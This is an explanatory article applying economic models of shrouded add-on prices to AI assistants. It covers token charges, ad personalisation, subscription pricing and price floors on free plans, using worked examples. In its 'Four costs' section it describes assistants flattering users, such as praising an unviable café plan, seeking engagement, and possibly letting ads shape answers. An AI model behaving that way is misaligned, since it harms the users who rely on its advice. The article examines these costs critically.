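# Hidden costs in AI assistants: does competition discipline add-on charges, data retention and engagement-seeking?

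## How AI assistants are sold and which costs users cannot see

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Some now also work as agents, which carry out tasks for the user, such as sending emails or ordering groceries, through accounts the user has given them access to.

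Most people who use an assistant pay nothing for it, and many others pay a flat monthly fee. Users in either group may face a charge that the plan's price did not include, lose control over private conversations, act on advice that was more flattering than good, or buy something because an advertiser paid for the suggestion. Industrial economics, which studies how firms compete, has models of when a firm hides part of what its product costs and when a rival gains by exposing it. For assistants, the practical question is whether users can count on competition to keep these hidden costs down.

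Unhappy ChatGPT users have large rivals to switch to, even on the lower estimates of those rivals' size. By late September 2026 OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Gemini has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is in every monthly count but only about one weekly count in four. Companies' own counts can also be well above outside estimates. The News in Data reports that in May, when Google was announcing 900 million monthly users for Gemini, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million, and 245 million for Claude.

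### Who pays for an assistant

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, sales to businesses, and "usage-based APIs", for which customers pay by the amount of text processed. Other companies use some mix of the same four.

For three years, most of OpenAI's revenue came from people paying $20 a month for the Plus plan (Muppidi, *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*). OpenAI now also sells Go, which costs $8 and carries ads. Its Pro plan costs $100 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), and in September it added a $500 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls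 Out Dots Worldwide*). That total includes business subscriptions, so the share of users who pay out of their own pocket is smaller.

Advertising helps pay for the rest. OpenAI shows ads only on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

Software developers pay by the token instead. They use an API (application programming interface), a connection through which their software sends text to another company's model and gets a reply. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, and it can be a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. A hundred tokens of English come to about 75 words. Model owners usually set prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text it reads. Google's API traffic alone has reached nearly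 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo.

OpenAI's combined income from these sources still falls short of its costs. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, according to a report in *The Information* that Forlini cites, and investors make up the difference. Google can draw on income from its older businesses instead. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts "Google Search and other" at $63.35 billion of the $127.58 billion in quarterly revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company. So an assistant can be cheap for reasons unrelated to hidden costs, which makes it harder to tell why its price is low.

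### Four costs that the price leaves out

Unexpected charges are the most familiar of these costs. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million tokens out. A question about a 3,000-token document, with a 500-token answer, costs 1.1 cents. If an agent instead works on a task for forty steps and rereads 50,000 tokens of notes and web pages at each step, it reads 2 million tokens, which cost $4 before any discount for repeated text. In both cases the customer typed one request and the published rate was the same. The choice of model can also change the bill. Forlini reports that OpenAI puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol at about one-seventh that of GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in OpenAI's own test. That difference matters to a customer who pays by the token but need not matter to one on a flat monthly plan.

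OpenAI chooses which ad to show by matching advertisers' offers with the topic of the current chat, the user's past chats, and the user's past interactions with ads. Using past chats this way requires the company to keep them, or something drawn from them. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and that users can switch the personalisation off. This use of conversations is public, but it is hidden in a weaker sense, because a person comparing an $8 plan with a $20 plan sees no separate price for the difference in how the company uses their conversations.

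Flattery from an assistant can harm users without their noticing. For example, a user might show an assistant a plan for a café whose rent is higher than any likely takings, and the assistant might praise the concept and suggest a name. The user enjoys the conversation but loses money months later, after signing the lease. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A related behaviour is engagement-seeking, which prolongs or multiplies conversations beyond what serves the user. An assistant that fully answers a question about train times and then offers to plan the whole weekend may be seeking engagement or may be trying to help, and it is hard to tell which from a single chat.

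Advertisers can also shape what the user sees. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes may get an ad for a meal kit; OpenAI's own illustration shows a sponsored enchilada kit beneath tips for a potluck dinner. The company labels such ads, separates them from the answer, and says that they do not influence it. Users can see where an ad is placed, but they cannot easily check whether advertising influenced the answer, because they never see the reply that the same model would have written without advertisers.

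### Add-ons, surcharges and shrouding

The vocabulary for these costs comes from a 2006 paper about hotels, banks and printers by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. It starts with the base good, the product that buyers compare when they choose a seller. This is the room for a hotel guest, and access to the assistant for an AI user.

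Gabaix and Laibson divide the later costs attached to the base good into add-ons, which the buyer could avoid with some effort, and surcharges, which the buyer cannot avoid. Hotel room service is an add-on because a guest can find a restaurant instead. The $4 agent run is an add-on because the customer could have set a spending limit or used a cheaper model. Ads on ChatGPT's free plan are also an add-on, since users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day. Sycophancy looks more like a surcharge, because a user can ask for blunt criticism but cannot remove the model's tendency to flatter.

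Shrouding means hiding a cost or feature that the firm could reveal at almost no expense, and unshrouding means revealing it. The definition leaves out costs that are obscure only because they are hard to explain. A published cost can still be shrouded. Hewlett-Packard published the cost of printing a page on its desk-jet printers, but Gabaix and Laibson found that, on the company's website, this figure was more clicks away from the printer's own page than any other information about the printer.

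A naive user ignores the hidden cost when choosing a product (Gabaix and Laibson say "myopic"). A sophisticated user expects the cost and takes it into account, even without knowing the amount. The terms do not describe intelligence. The paper cites a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Among the other 97 percent, those who never thought about ink were naive, but some may have guessed that ink would be expensive and allowed for it.

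### Why hidden costs ought to come out

If every buyer were sophisticated, shrouding should not survive. Gabaix and Laibson trace this argument to work by Boyan Jovanovic and Paul Milgrom in the early 1980s.

In a simple example, four equally good assistants have the same visible price, but each also has an unadvertised monthly charge of $0, $4, $8 or $12. Buyers know these four amounts but not which company charges which, so they expect the average, $6, from any company that doesn't disclose its charge. The $0 and $4 companies lose customers because buyers overestimate their charges, so they publish them. Buyers then expect $10 from the two companies that remain silent, so the $8 company publishes too. Buyers can now infer that the last company charges $12, so it gains nothing by staying silent and has to cut its charge or lose its customers.

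Economists call this unraveling. It can happen without a regulator or a public-spirited firm, but it requires buyers who notice when a company has left something out. Naive users infer nothing from a missing price, and Gabaix and Laibson show that with enough such users, every firm may go on hiding the cost even when advertising it would be free. Unraveling also requires claims that buyers can believe. Customers can check "no extra charges" against their next bill, but "our assistant doesn't flatter you" is much harder for them to test.

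### Three things that "discipline" can mean

People who say that competition disciplines firms may mean any of three effects. Rivals may return the hidden gains to users through lower visible prices. They may reveal the hidden cost. Or they may reduce the practice, by charging less for the add-on, deleting conversations sooner, or training the assistant to disagree when the user is wrong. Each effect can occur without the others, although in the story of the four assistants, revealing the hidden cost led directly to reducing the practice.

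For example, Gabaix and Laibson report that a printer's cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. Suppose a printer costs $120 to make and the average buyer will later pay $70 more for ink than the ink costs to supply. A firm that sells the printer for $120 makes $70 on each customer. A rival can charge $100 and still make $50, so competition pushes the price down until it reaches $50, where the $70 loss on the printer cancels the $70 profit on ink. Buyers on average then get the whole ink profit back through the lower printer price, but no firm has put the cost per page on the box, and ink is as expensive as before.

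The money also isn't returned to buyers in proportion to what each of them paid. Someone who prints a few pages a month gets a $120 printer for $50 and buys hardly any ink. A family that prints school projects in colour gets the same $70 discount but pays several times that amount in markups on ink. The claim that the money is "returned to users" is true of the average buyer, who may not resemble either of them.

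OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) similarly presents ads as support for free and low-cost access. Ad income may help explain why the plan with ads costs $8 a month and the plan without them costs $20, but it is too small so far to be the main reason. In August OpenAI put its ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ChatGPT's audience at more than 1 billion weekly users, or about a dollar per user per year. The gap between the two plans is $144 a year. Most of it probably reflects what the more expensive plan includes, and investors' money may be holding down both prices. If ad income grows, the comparison could look quite different in a few years.

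How much a lower price helps the user also depends on which cost it is meant to offset. A customer who overpaid for tokens by $10 and saved $10 on the subscription has lost nothing. For the café owner with the ruinous lease, only an assistant that questioned the rent would have helped, and a few dollars off the monthly plan does not make up for the loss.

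## Why competing firms hide add-on prices

In the story of the four assistants, firms disclosed every charge because buyers treated silence as a bad sign and shopped elsewhere. Buyers in Gabaix and Laibson's model are also suspicious, but they still choose the firm that hides its charge. They expect the charge to be high, but they know how to avoid it and like the low visible price.

### The hotel example

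Suppose a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but each ends up spending $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which we assume for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, because $80 plus the $20 from extras just covers the $100 cost.

Competition does lower the total price guests pay. Sarver (2024) compares the same hotel with a monopoly in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model. If guests value the stay at $120, a monopoly would charge $120 for the room and another $20 for the extras, so guests would pay $140, more than the stay is worth to them. With competition they pay $100, but the whole $40 saving comes from a lower room price, and the extras still cost $20.

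Now a rival chain called Transparent advertises that other hotels overcharge for extras and that its own are free. It has no income from extras, so it must charge $100 for the room. Guests who see the advertisement learn to plan ahead, perhaps by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. Gabaix and Laibson value this inconvenience at $10. Staying at Hilton therefore costs these guests $90 in total, including the $80 room, compared with $100 at Transparent. Hilton loses $20 on each of them, and Transparent has paid to inform guests who then book at Hilton.

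Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing: teaching users about hidden costs makes them less profitable without winning them over.

### The general model

The model has three stages. In the first, firms set a visible price and an add-on price, and decide whether to advertise the add-on price. Advertising it is free. In the second, users choose a firm. Sophisticated users take the add-on into account and assume the highest possible price if a firm does not advertise one. Naive users think about the add-on only if some firm advertises it, and even then only some of them notice. Those who do become wary of every firm's add-on. Anyone who expects the charge can also take steps to avoid it at this stage. In the third stage, everyone who has not taken those steps buys the add-on.

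Four quantities determine what happens:

- α is the share of users who are naive.
- p̄ is the most that a firm can charge for the add-on before users quit, complain or find a last-minute way out.
- e is what it costs a user, in money or trouble, to avoid the add-on in advance. It is smaller than p̄.
- μ is the average profit per user. It is zero under perfect competition and higher when users are reluctant to switch.

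Gabaix and Laibson prove that if α is greater than e/p̄, all firms can go on hiding the add-on price, and none gains by revealing it. The prices are then:

visible price = cost − αp̄ + μ, and add-on price = p̄.

If α is less than e/p̄, firms can all advertise the add-on price instead, and the prices are:

visible price = cost − e + μ, and add-on price = e.

The threshold comes from comparing a firm's add-on income when it hides the price and when it reveals it. A firm that hides the price can charge p̄, but only naive users pay it, so it collects an average of αp̄ per user. A firm that reveals the price can charge only e, because informed users would avoid a higher charge, but then everyone pays. Hiding earns more when αp̄ is greater than e, and a firm with more add-on income can afford a lower visible price. A firm that hides its add-on price also has no reason to set it below p̄, since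 naive users don't look at it and sophisticated users already assume the highest price.

Weaker competition raises μ and therefore the visible price, but it does not change the add-on price. Average profit is μ whether or not firms hide the charge, so in this model hiding it does not raise the industry's profit. Firms hide the charge only because each would lose by stopping.

### An assistant subscription

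Suppose a monthly plan costs $20 to supply and competition is perfect, so μ is zero. Every user reaches a usage limit during the month, and the company can then charge up to $10 for more usage that costs it nothing to provide. A user who plans ahead can avoid the charge with $4 worth of trouble, say by moving long jobs to another tool. Seventy percent of users are naive.

Firms hide the charge because 70 percent of users are naive, which is above the threshold of 4/10, or 40 percent. They expect to collect $7 of add-on income per user (70 percent of $10), and competition forces them to take that $7 off the plan, which sells for $13. A naive user pays $23 in total, $3 above the plan's $20 cost. A sophisticated user pays $13 and goes to $4 of trouble to avoid the charge, for a combined total of $17, or $3 below cost. That trouble is wasted, because the extra usage would have cost nothing to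 supply. Three users in ten go to this trouble, so the waste averages $1.20 per user.

An honest rival might offer the plan at $20 with the extra usage included, and explain why this is fairer. Naive users who miss the explanation see only that the rival charges $20 and the other firms charge $13. Users who follow it can work out that the other firms' plan will cost them only $17. To win them over, the rival would have to charge less than $17 for everything and lose more than $3 on each customer. The existing firms lose $7 on each sophisticated customer and would like to be rid of them, but a higher visible price would drive away the naive customers too.

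### The argument that rivals will educate buyers

In a 1995 article about a lawsuit over Kodak's photocopiers, the economist Carl Shapiro argued that a manufacturer could gain by being open about add-on prices. Owners could get many parts only from Kodak, and Kodak argued that competition among copier makers kept it from overcharging them. Shapiro reasoned that a manufacturer could raise the price of its machines towards cost, charge less for parts and service, and tell buyers that its total price was at or below its rivals'. Overpriced parts cause waste, so lowering their price would create a saving that the manufacturer and its customers could share. In the passage that Gabaix and Laibson quote, Shapiro concludes that manufacturers stand to gain from informing buyers even when the waste is small.

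In the subscription example, Shapiro's rival might charge $21 for everything. A naive user pays $23, so the offer would save that user $2 and earn the rival $1. But to win the user over, the rival has to explain how the current charges add up to $23, and a user who understands this can get the same service for $17.

Gabaix and Laibson agree with Shapiro about the waste but disagree about whether a rival can profit from removing it. In their model, that depends on the ratio αp̄/e, which is the discount a sophisticated user gets divided by the trouble of avoiding the charge. In the example, the user gets a $7 discount for $4 of trouble, a ratio of 1.75. When the ratio is above 1, sophisticated users stay where they are and firms can keep hiding the charge. When it is below 1, Shapiro is right, and a rival that discloses the charge wins those users. The ratio can differ between add-ons on the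 same product, so a company might advertise one charge and hide another.

Even with a ratio of 1.75, advertising the add-on price can also be a stable outcome if it informs more than three-sevenths of naive users. When all firms advertise, fewer than 40 percent of users then remain naive, and no firm can do better by charging $10 than by charging $4. But it is hard to move from hiding to advertising, because the first firm to disclose the charge loses money as long as the others hide it and sell the plan for $13.

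### Who pays when some users learn

A consumer group might try to tell users about add-on prices, which no firm will do. The table gives prices at three different shares of naive users, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Naive share | Visible price | Add-on price | Naive user's total | Sophisticated user's total, counting trouble | Waste per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $13 | $10, hidden | $23 | $17 | $1.20 |
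| 50% | $15 | $10, hidden | $25 | $19 | $2.00 |
| 30% | $16 | $4, advertised | $20 | $20 | None |

If the group brings the naive share down from 70 to 50 percent, the people it teaches gain $4 each, because their total falls from $23 to $19. Everyone else loses $2, since fewer naive users are left to pay for the discount, and waste goes up because more people are avoiding the charge. A campaign does good on balance only if it brings the naive share below 40 percent. Sarver also points out that voters may not object to the arrangement because nobody believes that they are naive, so everyone thinks they are getting the subsidy.

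Software that avoids fees for its owner should also raise what other people pay. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car-rental market, where language models played the renters, the assistants and six sellers. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel a pre-selected add-on online. A simpler simulation with rule-following agents had predicted that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more. With language models, the increase averaged $0.38 across thirty markets, with a margin of error of $0.94, so there may have been no increase. Sellers raised their daily rates by $4.40, but they also cut their fees, and renters without assistants paid lower fees too.

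This is some reason to doubt that the burden on other customers follows automatically. But the simulated renters weren't much like the model's naive users, who never think about the fee. The renters read the fine print on 82.5 percent of days and then often failed to act on it.

### Charges that nobody can avoid

In a footnote, Gabaix and Laibson consider compulsory surcharges, such as a hotel's cleaning fee. In the model, e is now greater than p̄. Firms still hide the charge and set it at p̄, but they now cut the visible price by the full p̄ because every user will pay the charge. In the subscription example, the plan would sell for $10, with a compulsory $10 charge later. Everyone would pay $20, and no user would subsidize another or waste effort avoiding the charge.

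The curse of debiasing does not apply here, since an informed user is as profitable as a naive one. Firms don't disclose add-on prices because doing so would not raise their profits. A firm that advertised $20 for everything would only match what informed users already pay, and any naive users it failed to inform would compare its $20 with the $10 its rivals advertise.

### When repeat buyers learn

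A user who meets the same charge every month may start to notice it, and Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to cover this. In an annual version of the plan, the $10 charge comes up twelve times. A naive user pays it for some months, then notices it and avoids it for the rest of the year. The threshold for hiding is then e/p̄ multiplied by twelve and divided by the number of months the user takes to notice.

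If users take eight months to catch on, the threshold is 60 percent. With 70 percent of users naive, firms can still hide the charge, and the discount on the annual plan is $56 (70 percent of eight $10 charges). If users catch on after six months, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and the proof no longer guarantees that hiding is stable. Firms can therefore hide a charge that users eventually notice, as long as enough users pay it for long enough to fund the discount.

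Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account. They expect any particular fee to start out hidden and expensive, then become cheaper as people learn about it. But new customers keep arriving, and old ones forget, especially when the sums are small. Gabaix and Laibson think the most important obstacle to this learning is that firms keep inventing new ways to hide charges.

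People probably learn faster when their ignorance costs them more. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) cites evidence from two markets. Mistakes are expensive for payday borrowers, and only the least experienced quarter of them underestimate how much they will borrow in future. But subscribers keep paying for services they no longer value, apparently because each charge is too small to be worth watching.

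Balzer and Young build this response into a model of people who misjudge their own future behaviour, such as a borrower who plans to repay early and then makes only the minimum payments. A monopolist in their model softens its terms a little, because harsher ones would push more customers to work out how the contract affects them. A competing firm that did the same would lose naive customers to a rival whose contract looked better to them. Competition can therefore make the terms harsher than a monopolist's, even as it returns money to customers. In some cases the effort of learning to avoid those terms outweighs the money, and customers end up worse off overall. The number of naive customers falls in such cases, so an observer could easily credit the market with educating people who were learning to protect themselves from its harsh terms.

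### High add-on prices without naive buyers

Rational buyers can face expensive add-ons too. *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (Ellison, 2005) studies two firms that reveal their add-on prices only when buyers arrive, as a hotel might with its minibar. Buyers correctly expect those prices to be high, but they need not pay more overall. If every firm charged exactly $17 more than it advertised, and everyone knew it, advertised prices would be $17 lower and buyers would pay the same total as before.

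Selling add-ons separately can raise firms' profits if the people who buy them are also the least likely to switch firms over a small price difference. Ellison calls the more price-sensitive users, who rarely buy add-ons, "cheapskates". Suppose a plan that costs $20 to supply sells for $18, and half its users buy a $10 add-on that costs nothing to provide. The firm earns $3 on the average user. Cutting the plan's price to $17 would mostly attract cheapskates. If only one newcomer in ten bought the add-on, the firm would lose an average of $2 on each newcomer, so it leaves the price alone. Its rival does the same, and both earn more than they would if the add-on came with the plan. The firms therefore keep some of the add-on income, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's model competition returns all of it to users on average.

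Ellison's argument explains why add-ons are expensive better than it explains why firms hide add-on prices. If advertising is free, a firm can advertise a slightly cheaper add-on with a slightly more expensive base good and take profitable customers from its rival. Ellison proves that hiding add-on prices is then against each firm's interest. He suggests that firms might still hide them because advertising extra prices may be expensive, comparison sites may list only the base price, or firms may tacitly agree not to advertise add-ons.

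Firms may also hide add-on prices because a warning would change some buyers' minds. Ellison imagines Hertz advertising a $97 weekly rental in Florida and adding that full insurance costs a little under $244 more. Some customers might then check their own car insurance and find that it already covers them. Gabaix and Laibson's paper grew out of this suggestion.

Researchers still treat biased buyers and costly searching as separate explanations for hidden fees, as *Nested search* (2026) does in its survey of earlier work. One way to tell them apart is to look at whether customers learn. Customers who think an add-on is worth the price should keep buying it, while those surprised by the charge should buy less next time. Gabaix and Laibson interpret the decline in bank fees as evidence that customers were surprised and learned. AI assistants may well have both kinds of customer, such as a law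 firm that knows and accepts the price of extra usage and a student who was unaware of it.

### Assumptions behind the result

The worked example treats extra usage as free to supply, but an AI company pays for computing. Sarver gives the threshold for an add-on that costs ĉ to supply as (e − ĉ)/(p̄ − ĉ). If the extra usage costs the company $2, the threshold falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, so firms can hide the charge even when fewer users are naive. The waste also falls, because a user who avoids the charge saves the company $2 of computing.

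Gabaix and Laibson also assume that a warning from one firm makes users wary of all firms. People may instead associate the charge only with the firm that mentioned it, which would give firms even less reason to disclose it. The model also assumes that every user buys from some firm, but some people would leave the market if they knew the full cost. By Gabaix and Laibson's figures, printing ten pages a day at ten cents a page costs $1,460 over four years, and some owners of a $50 printer might have done without one had they known. Magazines such as *Consumer Reports* counteract hidden charges by educating buyers, although Gabaix and Laibson note that commercial advisers can have their own reasons to give bad advice.

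The argument also assumes that a firm can't tell which customers will avoid the extras, which may be less true of AI assistants than of hotels. Hilton can't identify those guests when they check in, so it must offer everyone the discounted $80 rate. An AI company can see how each customer uses its service. If it could spot the sophisticated users and withhold the discount from them, they would have no reason to go to the trouble of avoiding the extras, and an honest rival charging $20 could win them.

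Finally, the company has to be able to lower the visible price by the full discount. In the example, the plan costs $20 to supply, so the $7 discount brings the visible price to $13. If the plan cost only $5 to supply, the same discount would make the visible price minus $2, and the company would have to pay people to sign up.

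## What changes when the visible price cannot fall below zero

Competition can return hidden income to users by lowering the visible price, but a free assistant's price is already zero and cannot fall further.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) find in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* that when the visible price reaches a price floor, firms can keep hidden income as profit, even when many rivals sell the same product. Firms do this most reliably with products that users would be better off without. The paper's main examples are credit cards and mutual funds, so applying its findings to AI assistants is an extrapolation.

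### Why firms rarely pay people to sign up

The law sets some price floors. American law stops mutual funds from treating new investors better than existing ones, so a fund can't offer a joining bonus. Other floors come from how customers behave. Someone who gets $50 for taking out a credit card can keep the money and go on paying with a different card. The bank makes its money from people who use its card, so it gains nothing from that bonus, and banks act as though zero were the lowest possible fee. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in their survey *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, add that a very low price can make buyers suspect a catch.

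Assistants are most like the credit cards, since a person can have accounts with several and use only one. A bonus would also attract people who want only the money. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016), in *Exploitative Innovation*, call these people arbitrageurs and prove that enough of them create a price floor at or slightly below zero. For example, if the hidden charge is $10, the product costs $2 to supply, and arbitrageurs can avoid the charge without effort, then arbitrageurs have to make up more than 80 percent of potential customers. But one person with a script can open thousands of accounts.

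### When hiding the charge pays

In the 2017 model, users cannot avoid the hidden charge, which makes it a surcharge and not an add-on. All users are naive to begin with. Any firm can reveal the surcharges at no cost, and if one does, every user learns what every firm charges. Six quantities matter:

- f is the price floor.
- ā is the largest surcharge that a firm can collect.
- c is the cost of supplying one user.
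- v is what the product is worth to a user.
- u is the benefit that the user would get from the next-best option, which may be another product or doing without.
- s is the firm's share of the market when every firm hides its surcharge.

The floor matters only if f is greater than c − ā. In that case, a firm that charges the floor price and the full surcharge profits from each user. If f is lower, competition can still return all the hidden income to users through the visible price.

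Suppose the floor binds and every firm hides its surcharge. Naive users ignore the surcharge, so each firm sets it at ā, and competition pushes the visible price down to the floor f. Each firm then earns f + ā − c on each of its own users, or s(f + ā − c) per user in the whole market.

Now suppose one firm reveals the surcharges. Informed users will pay no more than v − u in total, because above that price the next-best option is better. The firm can charge that amount and win the whole market, so it earns v − u − c per user. Hiding is at least as profitable as revealing when

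s(f + ā − c) ≥ v − u − c.

Heidhues and colleagues call this the Shrouding Condition. If it holds for every firm, there is a deceptive equilibrium, in which every firm hides the surcharges and none gains by revealing them. If it fails for even one firm, the surcharges are revealed and competition drives the total price down to cost.

A firm can profit by revealing the surcharges and undercutting its rivals by a cent if the product is worth its full price. If it isn't, users who learn the full price stop buying unless the firm cuts its total price to v − u, which may cost it more than the extra customers bring in. Firms can therefore keep hiding the surcharge only when their users would be better off with the next-best option.

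### A free assistant with a $10 surcharge

Suppose an assistant is free (f = 0), costs $2 a month to supply and is worth v = $11 a month to a user. The user's next-best option, perhaps an ordinary search engine, is worth u = $3, so v − u is $8. The example uses a $10 surcharge paid in money, because lost privacy and bad advice follow different rules.

A firm that hides the surcharge earns $8 on each of its own users, while a firm that reveals it can charge everyone in the market up to $8 and earn $6 on each. Hiding is at least as profitable as revealing only if the firm has at least 75 percent of the market (6/8). Two firms can't both have that share, so at least one reveals the surcharge, and the total price falls to $2.

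Then the search engine improves until it is worth $8 a month. The assistant is now worth only $3 more than the search engine, so a firm that reveals the surcharge can charge only $3 and earn $1 per user. The required share falls to 12.5 percent, and up to eight equal firms can all keep hiding. With exactly eight, hiding and revealing are equally profitable, so hiding is stable but other outcomes are possible. Naive users don't switch to the search engine because a free assistant still looks $3 better, although it actually leaves them $7 worse off.

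Small firms are the most likely to reveal the surcharge. A firm with 5 percent of the market makes only 40 cents per user in the market by hiding it and could make $1 by revealing it. Sophisticated users also make revealing more likely, because they foresee the surcharge and avoid it, which reduces the profit from hiding. If 40 percent of users are sophisticated, the market share a firm needs for hiding to be more profitable than revealing rises to about 21 percent, so at most four equal firms can keep hiding.

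It is optimistic to assume that one firm can inform everybody at no cost. Heidhues and colleagues show that if hiding is profitable and stable when revealing is free, it becomes the only stable outcome when revealing has any cost, however small.

### When a better product protects a worse one

If the next-best option is worth $10, the assistant is worth only $1 more, which is less than the $2 it costs to supply. A firm that revealed the surcharge would lose money on every sale, so hiding it is stable with any number of firms and any share of sophisticated users. Economists call such a product socially wasteful, and it sells only because buyers misunderstand its price.

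The same firms may sell the next-best option. Suppose they also offer a paid plan with no hidden charges, worth $15 a month to users and costing $5 to supply. Competition pushes its price down to $5, leaving users a benefit of $10. The free plan seems to offer a benefit of $11, so naive users choose it, but they get only $1 after the surcharge. Sophisticated users choose the paid plan. The firms make $8 on each naive user and nothing on sophisticated users.

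Heidhues and colleagues conclude that the inferior product, here the free plan, stays profitable because the superior one, the paid plan, exists. If a firm revealed the free plan's surcharge, naive users would move to the paid plan, where competition leaves no profit, so even a firm that sells only the paid plan has nothing to gain from revealing it. Sophisticated users, who might have put pressure on the free plan, have already left it.

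The paper describes the same pattern in American mutual funds. The number of actively managed funds, whose managers choose investments and charge high yearly fees, grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. The paper takes the common but disputed view that most of them are worse value than cheap funds that follow an index. Because firms make their profit on the inferior product, they also spend money promoting it, for example through advertising and brokers' commissions.

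A firm with an advantage in the better product may behave differently. Suppose one firm can supply the paid plan for $4 while its rivals need $5. It makes $1 on each customer who switches, so it gains by revealing the surcharge if it has less than 12.5 percent of the free users. The index-fund company Vanguard has argued for low fees for decades, but its margins are thin and it hasn't spent much on spreading the message. In 1999 it managed $442 billion and had an advertising budget of $8 million, about the same as that of a fund company one-hundredth its size.

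### Does a paid plan protect a free one?

An assistant's free plan with ads and its paid plan without them only partly resemble such a pair. The free plan has to be worse value than the paid one after counting everything, but for a person who asks three questions a week, a free plan with ads may well be better than paying $20 a month. The paid plan must also lack the hidden cost, and a plan without ads doesn't necessarily delete conversations any sooner. The paid plan also has to sell at close to cost. If a company makes a good margin on subscriptions, it gains whenever a free user upgrades, so it has some reason to point out the free plan's drawbacks.

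Most ChatGPT users stay on the free plan. The model would predict a split like this if most users were naive, but the split would look the same if most people didn't think a better plan was worth $20. Heidhues and colleagues treat silence about a profitable hidden charge as a sign that the product is inferior, because in a market with many firms, a small seller of a good product would gain by speaking up. There are only a handful of large assistants, so the companies' silence is weak evidence too.

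*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models online media platforms that can charge a subscription, show ads or do both. In the model, naive users underestimate how often an ad makes a product look right for them when it isn't. If such misleading ads are common enough, the platform steers naive users into an ad-heavy plan and sells sophisticated users a subscription. Naive users then buy too much of the advertised product, and its maker raises the price for everyone. Subscribers avoid the ads but still pay the higher price, whereas in Gabaix and Laibson's model sophisticated users gain from other people's naivety. Competition between platforms doesn't fully solve the problem, because naive users think the ads are more useful than they are. The ad-heavy plan becomes less likely if users learn from disappointing purchases.

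Assistants that sell other companies' products may add a further problem. *Deceptive Features on Platforms* (Johnen and Somogyi, 2024) finds that platforms have stronger incentives to hide sellers' fees than the sellers do.

### Competing with better free plans

A company that can't cut its price below zero can still raise its message limit or give free users a better model. OpenAI already gives users of its free plan more messages in return for seeing ads. Extra messages use computing power, so offering them is much like cutting the price, because the company gives up some profit on each user to attract more users.

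Heidhues and colleagues hold quality fixed in their basic model, but their condition can be used to work out what such a race could do. Suppose the assistant is worth $3 more than the alternative and every firm spends another $4 per user on computing. The profit from hiding the surcharge falls from $8 to $4 per user. If users value the extra computing at what it costs, a firm that reveals the surcharge can still make $1 on every user in the market. The market share each firm needs for hiding to be worthwhile therefore doubles to 25 percent, so at most four equal firms can keep hiding the surcharge. If the firms spent another $8 per user instead of $4, the profit from hiding would be zero.

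As with cheap printers, some users would gain much more than others. Someone who asks three questions a week gains little from a higher message limit but pays the same $10 surcharge as someone who chats all day.

The 2016 paper on innovation gives less reason for optimism about quality. It compares inventing a better product with inventing a new hidden charge, when rivals can copy either. Suppose a firm has a quarter of the market and finds a way to collect another $2 from each of its users. It gains 50 cents per user in the market even if every rival copies the idea, because the visible price is already at the floor and can't fall in response. If the firm instead makes its product $2 better and every rival copies that, it keeps the same users at the same price and gains nothing. It may even lose, since a better product makes revealing the surcharge more tempting.

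An improvement that rivals can't fully copy gives a firm a lasting advantage. For a wasteful product, even a slight lasting advantage wins every user. That would be worth at least $6 per user in the market to a firm that started with a quarter of them. For a valuable product the gain is smaller, because rivals who are losing users respond by revealing the surcharge. A company therefore has more reason to build a model that others can't match than to pay for a feature that they will all soon have.

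But in this model only one firm can innovate, and copying costs its rivals nothing. With message limits, by contrast, a rival has to pay for more computing to match a higher limit, and may lose users if it doesn't. Limits probably behave more like prices, so the zero price floor is likely to restrict competition between assistants less than the basic model assumes, at least while companies are competing hard for users.

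The floor also affects how much users gain from a cap on surcharges. If a law cut the largest permitted surcharge from $10 to $6, each user would save the full $4, because competition would still hold the visible price at zero. However, Heidhues and colleagues point out that a cap can make it more attractive for firms to invent new kinds of hidden charge.

### Offers aimed at naive users

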